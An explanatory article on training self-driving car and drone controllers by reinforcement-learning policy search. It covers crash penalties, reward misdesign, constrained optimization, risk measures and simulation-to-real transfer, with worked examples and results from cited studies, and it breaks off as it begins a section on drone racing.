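# Policy search with reinforcement learning for self-driving vehicles and drones, and the problem of deploying it safely

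## Policy search, and why a car or drone cannot simply learn from its crashes

Policy search is a way of building a controller by trial and error. An engineer starts with a controller full of adjustable numbers, usually a neural network, lets it drive or fly, scores what happened, and shifts the numbers towards whatever scored better. It is a form of reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning in which a program improves through rewards and penalties for its own actions. Researchers have applied RL to robots that walk and grasp, autonomous helicopters, cars, and quadrotors, which are small drones with four rotors. The method suits vehicles well except that some of the trials end in a crash.

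### What the method optimizes

Zhang, Kahn and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Control Policies for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles with MPC-Guided Policy Search*, taught a simulated 1.5 kg quadrotor to fly around a pillar, and their set-up has the usual parts. The *state* x is the vehicle's true physical condition, here 13 numbers giving its position, velocity, orientation and rate of turn. The *observation* o is the output of the onboard sensors, here 40 numbers that include 30 laser rangefinder distances but not the vehicle's position. The *action* u is the command, in this case four rotor speeds. The *policy* π is the rule that turns an observation into an action, and θ stands for all its adjustable numbers, or parameters. A *rollout* τ is one run of the policy from a start state to an end. Each one in this study lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds.

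Each step of a rollout earns a score. Control engineers usually write it as a cost ℓ to keep low, RL researchers as a *reward* r to make high, and one is simply the negative of the other. Policy search looks for the θ that minimizes the expected total cost:

J(θ) = E[ ℓ(x₁, u₁) + ℓ(x₂, u₂) + … + ℓ(x_T, u_T) ]

T is the number of steps, and E is the average over rollouts. Rollouts differ because start states vary, physics and sensors are noisy, and the policy picks its actions partly at random during training. Since J is an average, a policy can have an excellent J and still sometimes hit something, as long as collisions are rare or the penalty for them is small.

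### One update, step by step

Song, Romero and colleagues (2023), in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, used policy search to fly a racing drone through a series of gates. Their reward was roughly the distance gained towards the next gate, with 10 points off for a collision and 10 points added for finishing. Write R(τ) for the total reward of a rollout, and let J now be the expected reward, so that higher is better. One update of the policy is then

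θ ← θ + α ∇J(θ), where ∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) · Σₜ ∇ log π(uₜ | oₜ; θ) ]

In words:

1. Run the current policy many times and record every observation, action and reward.
2. For each recorded action, work out which way to shift θ to make that action more probable in that situation. This is the term ∇ log π.
3. Multiply by the total reward of the rollout, so that good rollouts pull θ towards their actions and bad ones push it away.
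4. Average over the rollouts and move θ a small distance, set by the learning rate α.

The probability of a rollout is a product of probabilities, some set by the vehicle's physics and the others by the policy. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the physics terms drop out of the gradient because they do not contain θ. The engineer can therefore estimate the gradient by observing many rollouts, without writing down equations of motion for the vehicle.

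A simple example shows how a crash contributes to the gradient. Suppose the policy has a single parameter θ, the average steering angle in radians (positive to the left), and draws the actual angle u from a bell curve around θ with a standard deviation of 0.1. For this policy, ∇ log π equals (u − θ)/0.01. With θ at 0, the car makes two one-step rollouts towards a parked truck. In one it steers 0.1 to the left, clears the truck and receives a reward of +10, which contributes 10 × 10 = 100 to the gradient. In the other it steers 0.1 to the right, hits the truck and receives −10, which contributes (−10) × (−10) = 100. The average is 100, so with a step size α of 0.0005, θ moves to 0.05 and the car now tends to pass on the left. The crash accounts for half of the change in θ. If both rollouts had received +10, their contributions would have cancelled and θ would not have moved.

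The most common practical algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), refines this recipe by limiting how much a single batch of rollouts can change the policy. Song and colleagues used a version of PPO.

The methods described so far are *model-free*, meaning they update the policy using only rollouts. A *model-based* method first uses the rollouts to fit a model of how the vehicle moves or how likely a collision is, then plans with the model or trains a policy inside it. Model-free methods are simpler, but model-based ones generally need fewer rollouts because every recorded step improves a model that the method can query any number of times. They still need experience, though, and Zhang and colleagues point out that a learned model is always inaccurate in the early stages, when a wrong prediction can crash a drone.

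### Why builders want it

In a conventional vehicle, one program estimates where the vehicle and the obstacles are, another plans a path, and a third follows it. Model predictive control (MPC) often does both the planning and the following. It uses a model of the vehicle to plan a short way ahead, carries out the first action, and then plans again from the new state. MPC works well when the state is known, but in a cluttered place, where the vehicle relies only on cameras and laser scanners, estimating the state can be the hardest part of the system.

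A learned policy can control a drone without explicitly estimating its position. Zhang and colleagues' network mapped laser distances directly to rotor speeds, learning perception and control together. They trained it by having model predictive control (MPC) fly the drone during training. With two hidden layers of 40 units, the network needed only about 3,400 multiplications per decision, whereas MPC must solve a new optimization problem at every step.

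Policy search can also account for effects further in the future than MPC can. MPC has to finish planning before the next command is due, which keeps its horizon short. Policy search optimizes in advance over whole rollouts, so it can take into account what happens many seconds after an action. Most methods reduce the weight of later rewards by a discount factor γ. With ten steps a second and γ at 0.99, a reward ten seconds away still has about 37% of its full weight.

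Song and colleagues argue that RL's biggest advantage over MPC is the range of objectives it can optimize. MPC needs a smooth and preferably simple objective, so engineers replace "fly the track fast" with "stay close to this precomputed trajectory". RL can directly maximize progress through the gates. On the real drone, their RL policy completed 85% of its attempts, with an average lap of 5.35 seconds. A controller that maximized progress along a reference path completed 50%, with an average lap of 5.54 seconds, and one that tracked a time-optimal trajectory crashed right after launch.

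That is a strong result for racing, but a reader who cares about safety should notice two things in it. Earlier work had flown the trajectory-tracking method on this track with a 100% success rate by holding the thrust back, at the price of a 6.12-second lap. Outside a race most people would take that trade. The policy also got its position from a motion-capture system with 36 cameras around the arena, so the experiment supports the claim about objectives and tells us nothing about doing without state estimation. (On a second, more powerful drone, a policy of the same kind flew 15 laps out of 15, again under motion capture.)

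### When classical control is enough

Many control problems don't need any of this. When Song and colleagues gave RL and MPC the same trajectory-tracking cost, RL followed the trajectory less closely than MPC did. In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025) reviewed earlier comparisons on quadrotors and found that they tended to favour RL by accident. Researchers had trained the policy on the exact task and objective, then compared it with a classical controller hand-tuned for hovering, partly because tuning on faster manoeuvres risks breaking the drone. Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues instead compared RL with a geometric controller, an explicit formula with eight tunable numbers, and gave both the same objective, trajectories and advance information about the path. Most of RL's advantage disappeared. The geometric controller settled closer to the target, while the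 RL policy recovered faster from a disturbance, so RL is better suited to agile flight than to slow, steady work.

Engineers usually train an RL agent to find out which side of that line they are on. *To Learn or Not to Learn* (Schulte, Eichelbeck and Althoff, 2026) proposes a two-part screening test that requires no training and uses a model of the system and some recorded runs.

Part one measures how much better knowledge of the system would be worth. From the recordings, the test works out how large the model's errors can get. It then simulates two MPC controllers under random disturbances of that size. The nominal controller plans as if there were no disturbances, and the oracle knows each of them in advance. The *knowledge advantage* κ is the share of the cost that the oracle saves:

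κ = average of (1 − oracle's cost ÷ nominal controller's cost)

If κ is close to 0, even perfect knowledge would barely help, so a learning controller has little to gain and the test stops there. If κ is high, the second part measures *learnability* ρ, which indicates whether the model's errors depend on the preceding state and action, a pattern a learner could exploit, or are just noise. The test computes a dependence score between the errors and the preceding states and actions, then compares it with the scores it gets after pairing the errors from one run with the states from another. The result ranges from 0, meaning no more dependence than chance would produce, to 1.

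Schulte and colleagues then trained RL agents anyway, to check whether the test was right. Three of their problems involve balancing a pole on a moving cart, one involves a chemical reactor, and one involves a simulated quadrotor that moves only in a vertical plane. The quadrotor hovers a few centimetres above the ground, where the cushion of air adds lift that the model leaves out.

| Problem | κ | ρ | Cost with MPC | Cost with best RL agent | Training runs in which RL beat MPC |
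|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole, noisy velocity | 0.11 | not needed | 101.4 | 103.5 | 0 of 5 |
| Cart and pole, noise in all states | 0.88 | 0.00 | 88.0 | 93.3 | 0 of 5 |
| Cart and pole, unmodelled friction and slope | 0.98 | 0.98 | 104.2 | 96.3 | 5 of 5 |
| Chemical reactor, wrong reaction rates | 0.003 | not needed | 1332.1 | 1345.5 | 0 of 5 |
| Quadrotor, unmodelled ground effect | 0.04 | not needed | 4.07 | 4.59 | 0 of 5 |

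The test was right on all five problems and ran up to 21 times faster than tuning and training the agents. But five problems is a small sample, and only one passed. None had a κ between 0.11 and 0.88, so the results don't show where in that range to set the threshold. A pass means only that RL may help. The identification step also took more than two hours once a system had ten outputs, which is a problem for controllers that work from a camera.

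The test has another gap, which matters for drones. Both controllers in part one minimize the same cost, so the test measures how much a better *model* would help. If Song and colleagues are right that RL wins by having a better *objective*, the test could screen out a problem on which RL would have won. The test seems most useful for the ordinary case of a vehicle with a decent model and a tracking task, where the likely answer is to use MPC and avoid the problem of training a policy safely.

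### The dilemma

For the problems that remain, somebody has to let the policy fail. Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, put it in one sentence: "the robot must first experience collisions in order to learn how to avoid collisions." The toy car above had the same problem. Its policy learned which side to pass on because one of the rollouts hit the truck. (Kahn and colleagues' own way out was to have the vehicle collect its collisions at low speed.)

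A million rollouts with an average crash rate of 1% would produce 10,000 crashes. In a simulator, each crash requires only a reset, and Song and colleagues trained their racing policy in about ten minutes on a workstation. With a real drone, a million 7.5-second rollouts would take 87 days of non-stop flying and 10,000 repairs. 1% is a low estimate, because early in Song and colleagues' training most rollouts ended with the drone hitting a gate or the ground.

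A 1% crash rate per rollout is far too high for a car. A 30-second rollout at 30 km/h covers 250 metres, so one crash per hundred rollouts is one crash every 25 km. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) cites human rates of one police-reported crash per 800,000 km in the United States and one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco, where driving is harder. A policy that succeeds 99% of the time would crash about a thousand times as often as human drivers in San Francisco.

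Learning from real crashes would be impractical even if the policy started out as a good driver. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained one of their policies on 630 years of simulated driving, which took 8 to 10 days on a single graphics processor. At 30 km/h, that is about 165 million km. A policy that drove like the average American from the start would have had about 200 police-reported crashes over that distance.

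### Training, a change of policy, and service

Crashes during training are the obvious danger, and the easiest one to move somewhere harmless. They are not the only one.

Each update also produces a controller that nobody has driven before. The gradient describes the average score near the old θ, so it doesn't guarantee how the new controller will handle any particular street or obstacle. A good safety record under the old parameters does not carry over to the new ones. Kahn and colleagues show a small example of this on a real drone. Before the first update, the drone flew slowly and avoided the obstacle. After one round of retraining it flew faster and hit the obstacle, and after the next round it flew fast and avoided it. Testing only the first version would not have revealed that the second was worse at avoiding the obstacle. Their retraining changed a collision predictor that feeds a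 planner, but the same problem applies to a policy network.

Danger remains after training because a vehicle in service meets situations and people that training did not include. Gigaflow, a driving system from 2025, reportedly went more than 3 million simulated km between incidents. It did so in *self-play*, where the traffic consisted of copies of the same policy, so the figure is not directly comparable with human drivers' records. *SPACeR* (2025), a paper on making such policies more human-like, identifies their divergence from human behaviour as a main obstacle to real deployment, because a policy that only maximizes reward may act unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people.

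Sisask and colleagues, who were trying to build something like Gigaflow for the Estonian city of Tartu, tested their trained policies in the driving simulator CARLA. They examined 110 red-light violations by one policy and attributed most of them to a difference in rules between CARLA and the training simulator. In about 16%, though, the car had swung into the oncoming lane to get around the stop line, because the training penalty applied only to crossing the line itself. In 14% of 117 stop-sign violations, the car failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. Taking care to avoid crashes during training would not have caught either habit, because the policy had learned both.

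How much this matters depends on the vehicle. Kahn and colleagues let a one-tenth-scale radio-controlled car hit things at full speed, with a target of 1.2 metres per second, and had a human pilot take over their small drone whenever a crash was imminent. Training on real machines like these is more a nuisance than a hazard. Even a light vehicle is more dangerous at high speed. Song and colleagues' 0.52 kg racing drone reached 108 km/h, at which it has about 230 joules of kinetic energy and would cross its 30-metre arena in a second, too fast for a human safety pilot to be much help. A 25 kg drone at 72 km/h has 5,000 joules and may have people underneath it. A 1,500 kg car at 50 km/h has about 145,000 joules, with people inside it and all around it, including drivers who never agreed to take part in an experiment. It is acceptable for the small drone to crash sometimes in training and a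 few times in service. The large drone should hardly ever crash once it leaves the test range, and the car should never crash in training and very rarely in its whole working life.

Developers who want to deploy such a policy therefore start by specifying the reward and the limit on harm. They then decide where failures may happen, whether in a simulator, in recorded driving and under an expert controller, or in mild form on the real vehicle. After that, they add a check on each action before the vehicle carries it out, search for failures too rare to find by chance, and release, monitor and update the policy.

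## Writing the reward and the safety limit

An engineer can include crashes in the reward as a penalty, which the policy trades off against progress, or count them separately as a safety cost and set a limit on that cost. The penalty is simpler because it works with any RL algorithm, but it is hard to find the right size for it.

### Choosing a penalty

*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) uses fairly typical reward values for city driving. At the end of a rollout, the policy receives +25 for success, −10 for hitting another vehicle, −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, and −15 for leaving the road. It also receives smaller rewards for speed and progress.

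Take a junction where the car needs a gap in the traffic. A reckless policy takes the first gap it sees, gets across in 90% of rollouts and hits a car in the other 10%. A cautious policy waits, gets across in 80% and runs out of time in the rest, which we can suppose scores 0. (The success rates are made up; the rewards are not.) Counting only the terminal rewards:

- Reckless: 0.9 × 25 − 0.1 × 10 = 21.5
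- Cautious: 0.8 × 25 = 20

The reckless policy scores higher, so policy search will move towards it. It would still score higher, by 21 to 20, if it hit pedestrians instead of cars. The penalty for leaving the road is also, oddly, larger than the penalty for hitting a car, so a policy that must choose between an empty verge and another vehicle scores better by hitting the vehicle.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, looked for this kind of error in 19 publications, ten of them in detail. For nine rewards, they could estimate the total for a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway and for a car that stays parked. Anyone would choose the parked car, but seven of the nine rewards gave the crash a higher score.

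They then asked how often a car may crash before staying parked scores better. Let p be the share of successful trips at which driving and parking come out equal:

G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

G is the total reward. If every crash happens halfway along the route, the distance per crash at this break-even point is (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × the route length. With the terminal rewards above and 0 for parking, p is 10/35 and p/(1 − p) is 0.4. On a 1 km route, driving therefore earns more reward than parking for any policy that averages more than 0.9 km per crash.

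None of the nine published rewards required safer driving than Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. The strictest would have approved a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often. (One of the nine came from a racing video game, where road standards don't apply.)

The formula can also be used to find the penalty for a target crash rate. If the target is the American average of one police-reported crash per 800,000 km, then on the same 1 km route p/(1 − p) has to be about 800,000, and the penalty has to be 25 × 800,000, or 20 million. Developers tune the penalty, but over a much narrower range. *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (2019), for example, traced the trade-off between safety and efficiency by varying the penalty from 1 to 5, against a reward of 1 for reaching the goal.

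### Why a rare accident is hard to learn from

*Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) explains why setting the penalty to 20 million is not an easy fix. Suppose a rollout ends in an accident with probability p and then scores −r, while every other rollout scores between −1 and 1. Accidents then contribute −pr to the expected reward. If pr is tiny, a policy that overtakes aggressively and occasionally crashes will score higher than one that sometimes stays behind. The penalty matters only if r is at least on the order of 1/p, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want it much larger.

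The trouble is what this does to the variance of the total reward R, which is E[R²] − (E[R])²:

1. Accidents alone contribute pr² to E[R²], so E[R²] is at least pr².
2. The average reward can be no further from zero than pr + (1 − p), so (E[R])² is at most (pr + 1 − p)².
3. The variance is therefore at least pr² − (pr + 1 − p)². When p is small and r is 1/p or more, this is roughly pr².
4. Setting r = 1/p gives a variance of about 1/p.

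The reward therefore gets noisier as accidents get rarer. If the accident probability p is one in a million and the penalty r is a million, accidents lower the average reward by 1, and the reward's standard deviation is about 1,000. The best and worst accident-free rollouts differ by 2. Measuring the average to within 0.1 (one standard error) takes 1,000² ÷ 0.1² = 100 million rollouts. At 30 seconds per rollout, evaluating one policy once takes 95 years of driving.

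Training works with far smaller batches. A batch of 10,000 rollouts has a 99% chance of containing no accident, and the update then favours whatever got past fastest, including near misses. In the other 1% of cases, the batch usually contains one accident, which lowers the batch average by 100. The update then pushes the policy away from everything the car did in that rollout, even though most of it had nothing to do with the accident.

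The usual remedy for noisy gradients is to subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, from each rollout's total. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that this doesn't help much here, because the baseline has to be estimated from the same highly variable rewards. If p is the probability of an accident in a rollout, a learner also needs 1/p rollouts on average to encounter its first one.

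This argument applies to a policy that is already good. A policy early in training crashes constantly, so it learns a lot even from a penalty of 10. Penalties can make a terrible policy decent, but they stop helping much well before the crash rate is acceptable for a car.

It also assumes that only the accident itself affects the score. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) covers alternatives, including penalties based on time to collision, the time left before two vehicles would collide at their current speed and heading. Near misses are much more common than accidents, so such a penalty gives the learner more frequent feedback. But time to collision is a proxy for safety, and a policy that keeps very large gaps may never merge. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues took collision avoidance away from the learner and gave it to a planner with hard limits, an approach that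 belongs with the checks on single actions.

### Limiting harm separately

The standard way to write down a separate limit is a *constrained Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process is the usual mathematical setting for RL, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The constrained version adds a safety cost and a limit d:

maximize J_R(θ) subject to J_C(θ) ≤ d

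J_R is the expected total reward of a rollout, and J_C is its expected total safety cost. If a collision adds a safety cost of 1 and ends the rollout, and nothing else adds to the safety cost, J_C is the probability of a collision per rollout. Setting d to 0.001 then allows, on average, one collision per thousand rollouts. This is a big practical advantage, because people can argue about a collision rate much more sensibly than about how many points to deduct for a collision.

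*Lagrangian methods* turn the limit back into a penalty, but one that adjusts itself. They work with

L(θ, λ) = J_R(θ) − λ (J_C(θ) − d)

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the current price of one unit of safety cost and never goes below zero. Training alternates between improving the policy and correcting the price:

1. Run the current policy and measure its average reward and average safety cost.
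2. Update θ by ordinary policy search, using reward minus λ times cost as the score.
3. Change the price: λ ← max(0, λ + β × (measured cost − d)), where β is a step size.
4. Repeat until the policy and the price settle.

Suppose d is 0.01, β is 100 and λ starts at 5. The policy collides in 4% of rollouts, so λ rises by 3 to 8. After the next policy update it collides in 3%, and λ rises to 10. λ keeps rising until collisions fall to 1%. If they fall further, λ decreases and the policy takes more risks.

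The penalty weight λ can overshoot because it keeps rising as long as the policy exceeds the limit. By the time collisions are down to 1%, λ may be so high that the car barely moves. Then λ falls, the car speeds up, and the collisions come back. The method also reacts only to collisions that have already happened, so it cannot prevent the early ones.

This method also doesn't solve the variance problem. λ settles at the penalty the engineer would otherwise have had to guess, which can be on the order of a million for a limit of one in a million. Nearly every batch of 10,000 rollouts shows a cost of zero, so λ drifts down even when the policy is over the limit. The method is more practical when the cost measures something that occurs often, such as following too closely, or when it is used with a *safety critic*, a learned estimate of the probability that an action leads to failure later.

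Achiam and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, tried to keep the policy approximately within the limit at every update, instead of only at the end. Their algorithm approximates how a small change in θ would affect reward and cost. It then picks the change with the highest predicted reward among those that keep the new policy close to the old one and the predicted cost below d. If the policy is so far over the limit that no such change exists, the update only reduces the cost.

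There is a proven bound on how far one such update can exceed the limit, but it contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99 the factor is 10,000, so the bound is too loose to certify a vehicle. The practical algorithm also predicts costs from a finite batch of rollouts, so, like the Lagrangian one, it satisfies its limit only approximately.

### What an average can hide

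Even a policy that meets its safety limit exactly meets it only on average. If the safety cost is impact speed, a car that hits something at 2 km/h in 5% of rollouts has the same average cost, 0.1 km/h, as one that hits something at 50 km/h in 0.2% of them.

| Measure | Frequent bumps | Rare hard crash |
|---|---|---|
| Average impact speed over all rollouts | 0.1 km/h | 0.1 km/h |
| Probability of any collision | 5% | 0.2% |
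| Average impact speed over the worst 1% of rollouts | 2 km/h | 10 km/h |

A limit on the average cost does not distinguish between these cars. A *chance constraint* limits the probability that the cost exceeds some threshold. With the threshold at zero and the permitted probability at 1%, it accepts the hard crash and rejects the bumps. A *tail-risk* constraint limits the average cost over the worst few rollouts, known as conditional value at risk, and it ranks the bumps as safer. For a car near people, the tail measure is closer to what matters, though one would also want to limit the collision probability. Both measures need many rollouts to estimate. A measure of the worst 1% uses only one rollout in a hundred, which worsens the shortage of rare events.

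*Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) took a simpler approach to caution in the racing simulator TORCS. It combined a reward of −2.5 for a catastrophe with a term for the variance of the predicted return. Variance is a rough substitute for tail risk because it counts unexpectedly good outcomes as well as bad ones.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026) compared several driving methods with and without constraints in CARLA, including a Lagrangian method and plain RL with a collision penalty. They also trained and tested each method in a harder scenario, in which neighbouring cars sometimes forced their way into the lane. The table gives the share of test runs without a collision.

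| Task | Plain RL | Lagrangian | Plain RL, forced lane changes | Lagrangian, forced lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane driving | 8.6% | 96.9% | 5.0% | 37.9% |
| Merging | 97.3% | 57.1% | 62.0% | 48.7% |
| Exiting | 62.1% | 40.0% | 27.5% | 64.2% |

The Lagrangian method did much better than plain RL in two-lane driving but worse in ordinary merging and exiting. Plain RL's 97.3% overstates how well it did, since it completed the merge in only 59.3% of runs. Neither method ever took the exit in the ordinary version. Strangely, the Lagrangian method had fewer collisions when exiting among the more aggressive cars. That looks more like a result of unstable training than a real effect of traffic, and Yan and colleagues report that its training sometimes nearly collapsed.

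This is weak evidence against Lagrangian methods in general. The comparison comes from a paper proposing a competing method, and it tested only one Lagrangian implementation, which learned the value of five discrete actions instead of adjusting a policy directly. The cars also knew each other's exact positions and drove at no more than 36 km/h. The comparison is good evidence for the narrower claim that a finished policy can still violate a safety limit included in its training objective. Yan and colleagues note that limits on expected cost permit violations, especially early in training or when conditions change.

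### Errors in the rest of the reward

When the safety limit covers only collisions, the reward has to cover every other aspect of driving. The most common problem with the reward is *reward shaping*, which means rewarding behaviour that usually goes with good driving instead of good driving itself. Knox and colleagues found clear cases in 13 of the 19 publications, including rewards for staying near the lane centre and penalties for changing lanes. A lane-change penalty discourages a vehicle from weaving, but also from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically.

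Some shaping is harmless. An engineer can give each state a score Φ, such as the distance already covered along the route, and add Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward at every step. Without discounting, these terms sum over a rollout to the final score minus the initial one, so driving in circles adds nothing. If every rollout also ends with the same Φ, the shaping cannot change which policy is best. Knox and colleagues recommend keeping the true reward separate from any shaping and reporting both. They also suggest starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its true value as the policy improves, which keeps the policy from learning early in training never to move.

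In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) instead removed most of the shaping. Their reward is essentially the share of the route completed. Serious infractions end the rollout, and lesser ones scale down the reward. Larger batches made PPO perform worse with a popular, more complicated reward but better with the simple one. This allowed them to train on 300 million steps in CARLA, where the policy scored 64 out of 100 on a benchmark of long routes, well ahead of RL methods with more complex rewards. In nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded driving, a policy trained on 500 million steps scored 91.3 when the other cars replayed their recordings and 90.6 when they reacted.

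That is a good argument for optimizing simple rewards, but they may not be strict enough about safety. If the only penalty for a crash is losing the reward for the rest of the route, a car that crashes halfway still earns half the reward, which is more than a parked car earns. The policy also received the true positions of the road users around it, so it didn't have to handle perception errors.

A simple reward also can't distinguish a pedestrian waiting on the pavement from one about to step into the road. Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DriveVLM-RL*, tried to make this distinction with vision-language models, which relate images to text. During training, one model compares a top-down view of the scene with the sentence "The road is clear with no car accidents" and with another sentence describing a collision. When a detector finds a person, bicycle, motorcycle or animal in the front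 camera image, a larger model uses several recent frames to generate a description of the danger, and the first model measures how well the camera image matches it. The combined score sets a target speed, down to zero for a dangerous scene. The reward then depends on how well the car matches that speed, stays centred, points along the road and avoids swaying. The trained policy runs without any of these models.

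On ten test routes in CARLA, the policy completed 57% of its trips, against 40% for the group's earlier method, which used only fixed sentences. It collided more often than the earlier method, averaging 0.20 collisions per trip against 0.10, but its average impact speed was lower, at 1.75 km/h against 10.09. These are averages over three training runs, which varied a lot. In four unfamiliar towns, its success rate fell to an average of 5.8%, below the 14.3% of a policy trained with a hand-written reward for smooth driving. Its collisions there were still slower than that policy's, at about 5 km/h against 11.

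Huang and colleagues also removed the collision penalty to test whether a policy could learn safety from the language-based reward alone. Near the end of training, 27% of rollouts still included a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist, compared with 33% and 34% for the two other methods. The descriptions helped a little, but they are a poor replacement for a safety limit. A learned reward is also harder to audit, since nobody can read from it the crash rate above which parking the car would score higher than driving.

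### Signs of a bad reward

A low collision rate can mean that the vehicle barely moved, so collision rates mean little without distance travelled and impact speed. One of Huang and colleagues' comparison policies received −1 for a collision and 0 for everything else. It averaged only 0.07 collisions per trip in testing because it travelled 1.5 metres per trip at 0.45 km/h. Another policy, whose reward was a weighted sum of speed, collision and comfort terms, drove faster than any other, at 24 km/h, but crashed on half of its trips at an average of 16 km/h.

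Another sign is that the total reward rises while the driving gets worse by an independent measure. When that happens, Knox and colleagues suggest taking a recorded rollout that shows the bad behaviour, editing it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and scoring both versions. If the bad version scores higher, the reward has a loophole. Sisask and colleagues' cars exploited one when they learned to swing around the stop line.

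All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted their reward by trial and error until the policy looked satisfactory. A reward tuned this way may suit only the algorithm, training time and roads that the team used.

Details missing from a paper are also worth tracking down. Of the ten publications that Knox and colleagues studied closely, only one fully specified the reward, the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end a rollout. Those ending conditions can act as a hidden penalty. In Huang and colleagues' test without a collision penalty, hitting a vehicle still ended the rollout, so the policy lost all the reward it could have earned afterwards.

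## Letting the failures happen in simulation

After setting the reward and the safety limit, a developer usually trains the policy in a simulator, where it can crash as often as it needs to. The developer then copies the trained network onto a real car or drone. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers about 100 papers that used the CARLA simulator and lists transfer to the real world as an open problem.

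The problem is the *sim-to-real gap*, the loss of performance when a policy trained in simulation runs on a real vehicle in real surroundings. Every simulator has errors, and policy search will fit the policy to them as readily as to the true physics.

### One policy for many possible helicopters

Bagnell and Schneider (2001), in *Autonomous Helicopter Control using Reinforcement Learning Policy Search Methods*, trained a controller for a robot helicopter on models fitted to its flight data. A limited amount of flight data fits many models almost equally well, so they searched for a policy that did well on average across a distribution of plausible models. The traditional method was to fit the single most likely model and find the best policy for it, as if the model were exactly right. Bagnell and Schneider then flew the real helicopter with their controller and found it robust.

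An example with one uncertain number, b, shows why this helps. Suppose the helicopter has drifted a distance e from where it should hover. At each step the controller commands a correction of k × e, and the helicopter moves b times the commanded distance, so the remaining error is (1 − kb) × e. A b of about 1 fits the flight data best, but 0.5 and 2 fit nearly as well.

| True response b | Error left after one step, k = 1 | Error left after one step, k = 2/3 |
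|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 67% |
| 1 | 0% | 33% |
| 2 | −100% | −33% |

Policy search on the best single model picks k = 1, which removes the whole error at once if b is 1. If b is 2, the helicopter overshoots to the same distance on the other side and keeps swinging back and forth forever. Minimizing the average squared error over all three models gives k = 2/3. That controller is slower when b is 1, but it brings the helicopter to its hover point in all three models.

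*Domain randomization* applies the same idea to many settings at once. The policy now maximizes

E_ξ [ J(θ, ξ) ]

where ξ is a list of simulator settings, such as mass, drag, motor strength and sensor noise, and J(θ, ξ) is the expected reward in a simulator with those settings. The simulator draws a new ξ for each rollout, so the policy never gets to practise on one exact vehicle.

Bagnell and Schneider derived their distribution from flight data, but engineers who use domain randomization often just choose a range for each setting. A narrow range may leave out the real vehicle, and a wide one makes the policy correct errors more slowly. For example, adding b = 4 to the three models above lowers the best k to about 0.35, which leaves 65% of the error after each step when b is 1.

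Averaging over randomized rollouts can also hide how crashes are distributed across vehicles. Sensor noise changes from moment to moment, but a drone keeps the same mass and motors from one flight to the next. If a policy crashes in 1% of randomized rollouts, it may crash now and then on every vehicle, or nearly every time on one vehicle in a hundred. The developer can tell which by sorting the crashes by the simulator settings that produced them.

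### From measurements to the first flight

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *E2E-Fly*, built a pipeline that takes a quadrotor policy all the way from training to flight. In outline, the work goes like this:

1. *Measure the vehicle.* This is *system identification*. The engineer records commands and the motion that follows them, then adjusts the simulator's settings until its predictions match. For a drone, the settings include its mass, its resistance to turning, the thrust of its motors and the delay before a command takes effect.
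2. *Build the simulator.* Sun and colleagues use one called VisFly, which can render up to 6,000 small depth images a second.
3. *Randomize it.* They vary the physics during training, add realistic sensor noise and compensate for the control delay.
4. *Train.* The policy outputs a total thrust and three rates of rotation, which a conventional low-level controller turns into motor speeds. For obstacle avoidance and racing, training starts with easy versions of the task.
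5. *Check in a second simulator.* The frozen policy, whose parameters no longer change, flies in AirSim, which other developers built with different software.
6. *Fly.* The first flights take place in an empty room with imaginary obstacles. Motion-capture cameras track the real drone, the simulator renders what its sensors would pick up if the obstacles were there, and the policy flies the real drone on those images. Real obstacles come afterwards.

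The imaginary obstacles are a clever compromise because the motors, the air and the delays are real, but flying into a virtual wall doesn't break anything.

For step 4, Sun and colleagues offer PPO and a method that uses the simulator's equations. PPO estimates the gradient from many noisy rollouts. In a *differentiable simulator*, the computer can calculate the gradient exactly by applying the chain rule through every step of a rollout, from the policy's parameters to the commands, the motion and the reward. This takes much less simulated experience, but the reward has to be smooth. A flat −10 for hitting a wall provides no gradient, because flying a millimetre closer doesn't change the reward until the drone touches the wall. The engineer therefore has to add a penalty that rises as the drone approaches the wall, which brings back the difficulties of reward shaping.

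Sun and colleagues flew policies for six tasks on two quadrotors without further training on the real machines. They also compared their pipeline with twelve earlier simulators and platforms. Five of those supported tests that combine real hardware with simulated surroundings, and none came with a check in a second simulator. Such a check is easy to run and catches a policy that depends on the quirks of one program, but it misses errors that both programs share, such as failing to simulate the air that rebounds from a wall onto the propellers.

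### Drones against champions

*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) presented Swift, a racing drone that provided the best-known test of a simulator-trained policy against human experts. Swift raced with only its own camera, motion sensors and computer, whereas Song and colleagues' racing policy relied on motion capture.

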